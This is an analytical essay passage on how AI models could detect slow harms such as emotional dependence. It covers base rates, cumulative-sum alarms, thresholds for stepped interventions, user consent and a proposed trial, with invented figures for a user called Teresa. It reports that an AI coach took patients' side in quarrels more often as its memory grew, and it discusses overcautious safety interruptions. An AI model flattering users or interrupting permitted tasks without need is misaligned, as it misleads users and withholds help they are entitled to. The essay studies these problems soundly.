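Suppose an assistant has a million users, of whom 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 people, have a slow harm. (The percentage is OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment, and the rest of the example is invented.) A detector flags 90 per cent of the people with the harm (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of the others (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 people with the harm and 9,985 without it, so only about 12 per cent of its flags would be correct. If the specificity rose to 99.9 per cent, the false flags would fall to about 1,000, and about 57 per cent of all flags would be correct.

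With the first set of invented values, 12 per cent is just enough to justify the question about choir, but even 57 per cent is too low to justify the call to Teresa's sister. To reach 80 per cent, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,000 users without the harm.

Real detectors may be much worse. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, used phone location data to track 28 people with bipolar disorder, most of them for at least ten months. They compared each person's movements with that person's own baseline to look for signs of depression or mania. No single measure achieved both a sensitivity and a specificity above 70 per cent. If a detector achieved 70 per cent on both, one in 290 of its flags would be correct in the imaginary population. An earlier analysis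 of the same patients, by Ludwig and colleagues, found that the patients' own mood reports identified current episodes better than phone data did, which is a reason to ask people about their mood instead of inferring it.

Acting on flags can be worthwhile even when few of them are correct. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic analysis of American primary care which found that, at an assumed specificity of 95 per cent, safety planning and telephone calls would be worth their cost if just 0.8 per cent of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the figure was 1.7 per cent. Most slow harms are less serious than a suicide attempt, so acting on them would generally require a higher share of correct flags.

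The definition of harm matters as much as the detector. If 3 per cent of users had a slow harm, 74 per cent of the flags raised by the same detector, with 99 per cent specificity, would be correct. A company could therefore make its detector look more accurate by widening the definition until it covered many people who are content.

Asking flagged users whether they want help is a better way to raise the share who are real cases. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that clarifies ambiguous statements before deciding whether to escalate. Suppose the assistant gently asks all 11,335 flagged users, and 80 per cent of the real cases but 5 per cent of the others say they would like help. That leaves 1,080 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 68 per cent of the remaining users are real cases. Offering them help is also hardly paternalistic,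 because they have said they want it.

### Adding up small signs

So far the calculation treats detection as a single test, but Teresa's decline shows only across many weeks. Factories have long had a method for this kind of problem. A machine that fills bottles slightly too full may never produce one that looks wrong, so an inspector adds up the small errors instead. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, trace this cumulative sum method to work by Page in 1954 and apply it to hospital births. A simple version is

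S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score for week t, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. The allowance, k, is the score that counts as normal. The system raises an alarm when S reaches the alarm level, h. Without the "max", good weeks could push the total below zero and hide a later decline.

Setting a threshold also requires deciding what to score. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' answers suggested that frequency of chatbot use and changes in behaviour may indicate dependence better than session length. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that short-term relief can mask a longer decline, so a user's good mood at the end of a conversation shouldn't lower the risk score.

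Suppose Teresa gets one point in any week when she uses the assistant on more days than she did in January, one if she mentions dropping a plan with other people, and one if she hands it a personal decision. With k = 1 and h = 3, her invented scores from the beginning of April produce these totals:

| Week | Score | Score minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
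| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 (alarm) |

No single week scores 3, but the total reaches 3 in the sixth week, in the middle of May, before her manager offers her the team leader's job. A user who scored 1 every week would never trigger an alarm.

A total of 3 doesn't give the probability that Teresa is in trouble. Before a company can use the cost rule, researchers have to follow up people whose totals reached 3 and find out what share of them had a problem.

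### Where a running total goes wrong

The method depends on knowing the person's normal score. If the system calculates Teresa's from April and May, when she is already drifting, it will set k at her average of 1.5. Her total will never rise above 1, and no alarm will sound. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* describes this problem in people who were coming off antidepressants. If their restlessness was already rising during the baseline period, the chart would be less sensitive to a later rise. A continuously updated baseline has the same weakness, because a slow change gradually becomes part of it.

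A fixed baseline causes different mistakes. Teresa might start a job with night shifts, or the company might release a chattier model that raises everyone's scores at once. The company should therefore re-estimate k after each release, using people whose lives haven't changed much.

In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) adjusted simulated daily mood ratings for weekends and unpleasant events before looking for signs of depression. The adjusted charts gave warnings up to 16 days earlier than the standard chart, without more frequent false alarms. But the simulated baseline contained 300 ratings, which would take Teresa almost six years to collect at one score a week. A weekly chart would therefore have to rely on a much rougher idea of what is normal for her.

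Repeated testing also produces more false positives than a single test. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* estimates that a test with 98 per cent specificity, taken every two years from age 50, wrongly flags about 18 per cent of healthy people by age 74. A weekly check on a chatbot user is far more frequent.

Suppose a contented user scores 0 in 30 per cent of weeks, 1 in 50 per cent and 2 in 20 per cent, and that one week doesn't affect the next. With Teresa's settings, this user would trigger a false alarm about every 41 weeks on average, and a million such users would produce roughly 24,000 false alarms a week. Raising the threshold h from 3 to 6 would lengthen the average gap between false alarms to almost five years, but someone drifting at Teresa's pace would then take about twelve weeks to trigger an alarm instead of six. Teresa's alarm would come in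 late June, quite possibly after she has turned down the job.

Hospitals face the same trade-off. Sibanda and Sibanda monitored how many babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth, using charts designed to detect a 50 per cent increase in the odds of this. Among women giving birth for the first time, raising the alarm level reduced false alarms from about one every 1,730 births to about one every 4,420, but increased the number of births needed to detect a real increase from about 710 to about 1,300.

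False alarms also have lasting effects. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* notes that false positives can cause stress, strain relationships and make people less likely to attend later screening. Users may similarly learn to ignore an assistant's warnings after false alarms.

After an alarm in their hospital chart, Sibanda and Sibanda stop monitoring, check the data before looking for a cause, and then restart monitoring. For an assistant, checking the data mostly means asking the user. If Teresa says choir has finished for the summer, the assistant should reset her total to zero and stop counting missed rehearsals. If she says she misses choir, she can decide what to do, and the total can start again from zero so that the assistant doesn't raise the subject again without new evidence.

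It is harder to decide what to do when she ignores the question. If the total restarts at zero each time, she may get the same question every six weeks. The assistant could double the alarm level after the first unanswered question and stop asking after the second. Opening a new conversation shouldn't reset the total, because it doesn't change anything in her life.

### Matching each step to a threshold

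The table applies the cost rule to the intervention ladder. All the numbers are invented, and B is based on a typical case of the harm.

| Step | B | C | Act above | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the tone | – | – | No threshold | Reduce flattery for everybody |
| Name a pattern | 9 | 1 | 10% | Ask, and drop the subject if she declines |
| Suggest a break or other support | 8 | 2 | 20% | Keep helping |
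| Refuse part of a request | 5 | 5 | 50% | Refuse only what feeds the harm |
| Give crisis resources | 99 | 1 | 1% | Use the probability of a suicidal crisis |
| Pass the conversation to a reviewer | 30 | 70 | 70% | Get her consent first |
| Contact a third party | 20 | 80 | 80% | Only someone she has chosen in advance |

Crisis resources have the lowest threshold even though they are the fifth step on the ladder, because the ladder ranks steps by how much they intrude, while the threshold also depends on how much good they do. An assistant therefore shouldn't work through the steps in order. If Teresa wrote that she wanted to die, the assistant should give her a crisis number at once, whatever her running total was.

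The reverse mistake is to treat a persistent problem as an emergency. Six more weeks of high scores would be stronger evidence that Teresa's pattern is real, but wouldn't make the pattern much more dangerous. They would strengthen the case for asking her again or suggesting a link worker, but not for bringing in her sister. For slow harm alone, the top two steps should probably be available only to users who have asked for them.

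### Who should choose the values?

Statistics can provide the probability of harm but not the value of being left alone. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, propose labelling the threshold axis of their graphs "preference" for much the same reason. Djulbegovic and colleagues likewise let a patient weigh the harms of a treatment more or less heavily than those of the disease.

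The user should choose the threshold for the gentler steps, since she gets both the benefit and the annoyance. Without showing her B and C, the assistant could ask whether she wants it to mention patterns early, only when they seem serious, or never, alongside any other limits she sets. Many people will never answer, so the default still matters. As with other limits, the assistant should ask again from time to time.

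Clinicians and support workers are better placed to define what counts as a real case, judge how serious it is, and notice when a threshold doesn't suit someone. In *Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control*, a pilot study of people with cystic fibrosis, each patient had personal charts, and clinical teams could change the thresholds if there were too many needless alerts. An assistant's users have no such team, so the assistant would have to learn from their complaints.

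Companies have the data to estimate probabilities, but they shouldn't decide alone how bad each kind of error is. A company loses little if its assistant misses a case of isolation but may lose a customer if the assistant makes an unwelcome remark, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. For suicide, fear of lawsuits may lead it to set the threshold too low.

Regulators know too little about individual users to choose a value of h. But they can forbid the most intrusive steps without consent and require companies to publish how often their systems are wrong. Vecchione and colleagues call for public audit trails and reports to state attorneys general, covering false positive rates, false negative rates, and how long it takes to hand a user off to other help. To calculate a false negative rate, a company has to check users it hasn't flagged, and this check is probably the most useful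 thing such a rule would require.

### Proposals for stepped safeguards

Several researchers have proposed safeguards that come in steps, and some have tried them. The safeguards differ mainly in how a user moves from one step to the next and whether needless interventions count as mistakes.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health support workers in London. Their scale of assistant responses has five levels: no acknowledgement of the distress, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to get it, and putting safety before the user's task. Two of the workers chose the level they expected in nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They expected only a gentle suggestion in the mildest depression scenario, in which a user mentions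 problems such as poor sleep and withdrawing from people.

The researchers then gave six models the same five signs of distress, either together in one message or one at a time over 21 messages about everyday tasks. GPT-5.5 met the workers' standard in 59 per cent of conversations when the signs came together and in 3 per cent when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell less, from 97 to 87 per cent. The support workers expected nearly the same response in both cases. Four of the six models responded poorly when the signs added up within a single conversation, and signs spread over six months would presumably be harder for them to catch.

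These models ran without the system prompts and extra safeguards of finished products, so the finished products may do better. The standard also counted a reply stronger than the workers expected as a success, so a model that interrupted every task to talk about safety would have passed. The scoring guide in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* is better here because it has a category for replies that are more urgent or restrictive than the message warrants.

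*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to keeping a running total. The system reads entries in a Korean journalling app and either does nothing, checks in gently or offers crisis resources. It offers crisis resources after three consecutive days at the check-in level, or five days out of seven. Kim chose the cut-offs for the daily scores by judgement and adjusted them during use. Only ten people took part. The interventions were switched on for 36 entries, which led to four check-ins and no crisis response.

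Kim designed the system not to treat high energy as an illness. In a test with invented diaries, it left a happily absorbed writer alone in all ten entries. But it did nothing for eight consecutive days while another writer barely slept, spent heavily and stopped taking medication. A more capable model, with extra labels for such signs, detected the problem on six of those days and still left the happy writer alone. Better detection can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, at least in a small test. The seven-day window is still too short for someone like Teresa. Moving from check-ins to crisis resources because a mood has persisted also wrongly treats duration as danger.

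*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment, an AI coach that therapy patients used between sessions in more than 350,000 conversations. When a separate model detects mild concern, the coach checks in with the patient and suggests support. When the model detects serious danger, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides when to restore access.

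Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company changed the threshold. Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions and no loss of detection, but they give no figures, and three of the five work for the company. Even so, a threshold that people can correct after launch is more useful than one that only looked right beforehand. The clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, which would help the company find cases the system misses.

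They also had a problem with memory. As the coach accumulated more of patients' accounts of events, it took their side in quarrels more often, and the company reduced this by giving it less of the earlier conversation. An assistant that tracks slow harm needs a long record, but the same record may make it more sycophantic. The obvious solution is to keep the weekly scores separate from what the assistant reads before it replies.

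Other proposals don't require scoring each person. Vecchione and colleagues suggest stronger support for stopping points that users set, and "time-based downshifts" when a conversation becomes long or repetitive. These need little monitoring, though time alone is a poor guide to harm. Shi and colleagues want regulators to look at the trajectory instead of the single session, and would require chatbots to be open with users about that trajectory. Such openness may be the best option for many people. If Teresa could see a chart of her use since January, she could decide what it meant, and nobody would have to choose an alarm level for her.

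Li and colleagues argue that more restrictive measures need stronger evidence, and that companies can test reversible measures while that evidence develops. Asking about choir is among the most reversible interventions, so it is a good place to start.

### A trial to find out whether asking helps

A suitable trial would compare a remark based on the user's own pattern with a generic reminder to take a break and with saying nothing. The reminder requires no monitoring, so if it works just as well as the remark, the company has no reason to keep a record of anyone's social life.

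Researchers independent of the company would recruit adults who agree to have their conversations scored and know that the assistant may comment on how they use it. Everyone would be scored the same way. When someone's total reached the alarm level, the researchers would send them a short questionnaire about loneliness and reliance. They would then randomly assign the people whose answers suggested a problem to one of the three groups. All three groups would keep the usual emergency protections.

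Screening people with the questionnaire allows a much smaller trial. Suppose a remark reduces loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations in people who have a problem and does nothing for anyone else. If only 12 per cent of the flagged users have a problem, the average effect is 0.036, and the researchers would need about 12,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. If screening raises that share to 68 per cent, the average effect is about 0.2, and they would need about 400 per group, plus extra to allow for dropout. But answering the questions may itself make people reflect, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

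The main outcome should be loneliness after six months, since a remark might work for a week and then wear off. The researchers should also measure:

- time spent with other people in person;
- whether participants, after seeing a summary of their use, are content with it and would have wanted a remark;
- harms such as annoyance, confiding less, or losing help they relied on;
- whether they moved to another assistant.

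Participants should answer these surveys even if they stop using the assistant, and the analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group. The number of messages shouldn't be a measure of success, since people may send fewer because they are doing better or because the assistant annoys them.

The researchers could estimate the other figures for the threshold from two smaller samples. Among flagged users whose questionnaires showed no problem, they could randomly give the remark to some and not to others, to measure how much harm a false positive does. They could also send the questionnaire to a random sample of unflagged users to estimate how many real cases go unflagged.

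A different design, the micro-randomised trial, suits the question of wording. *MCMTC*, a guide to designing such trials, explains that they repeatedly assign the same person to different options to measure short-term effects. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day trial that assigned participants each day to one of six kinds of supportive text message or to none, and asked about their mood three hours later. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a plan to use both designs for a chatbot for people with chronic pain: four weeks with or without triggered interventions, then a 12-week micro-randomised trial. For slow harm, a micro-randomised trial could show which question people are willing to answer, but not whether they are less lonely months later.

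The trial also needs a stopping rule, fixed in advance. An independent board would review suicide attempts and other serious events as they happened, and could pause the trial at any time. It would compare the groups once, when half the participants had reached six months. It would stop the remarks if the group receiving them was lonelier than the silent group and chance would produce such a gap less than 5 per cent of the time. It would end the trial early for benefit only if chance would produce the difference less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The standard for benefit is stricter because an early success may fade, and because each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false positive. Any participant who showed signs of a crisis would get the ordinary emergency response straight away, and anyone could turn the remarks off.

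The researchers should also say beforehand what the company would do after each result. If the remarks help, the trial's estimates of B and C replace the invented ones and give a threshold for asking. If they do no better than a generic reminder, the company should use the reminder and delete the scores. If neither does better than silence, B is close to zero, and the assistant shouldn't raise the subject, whatever the total.
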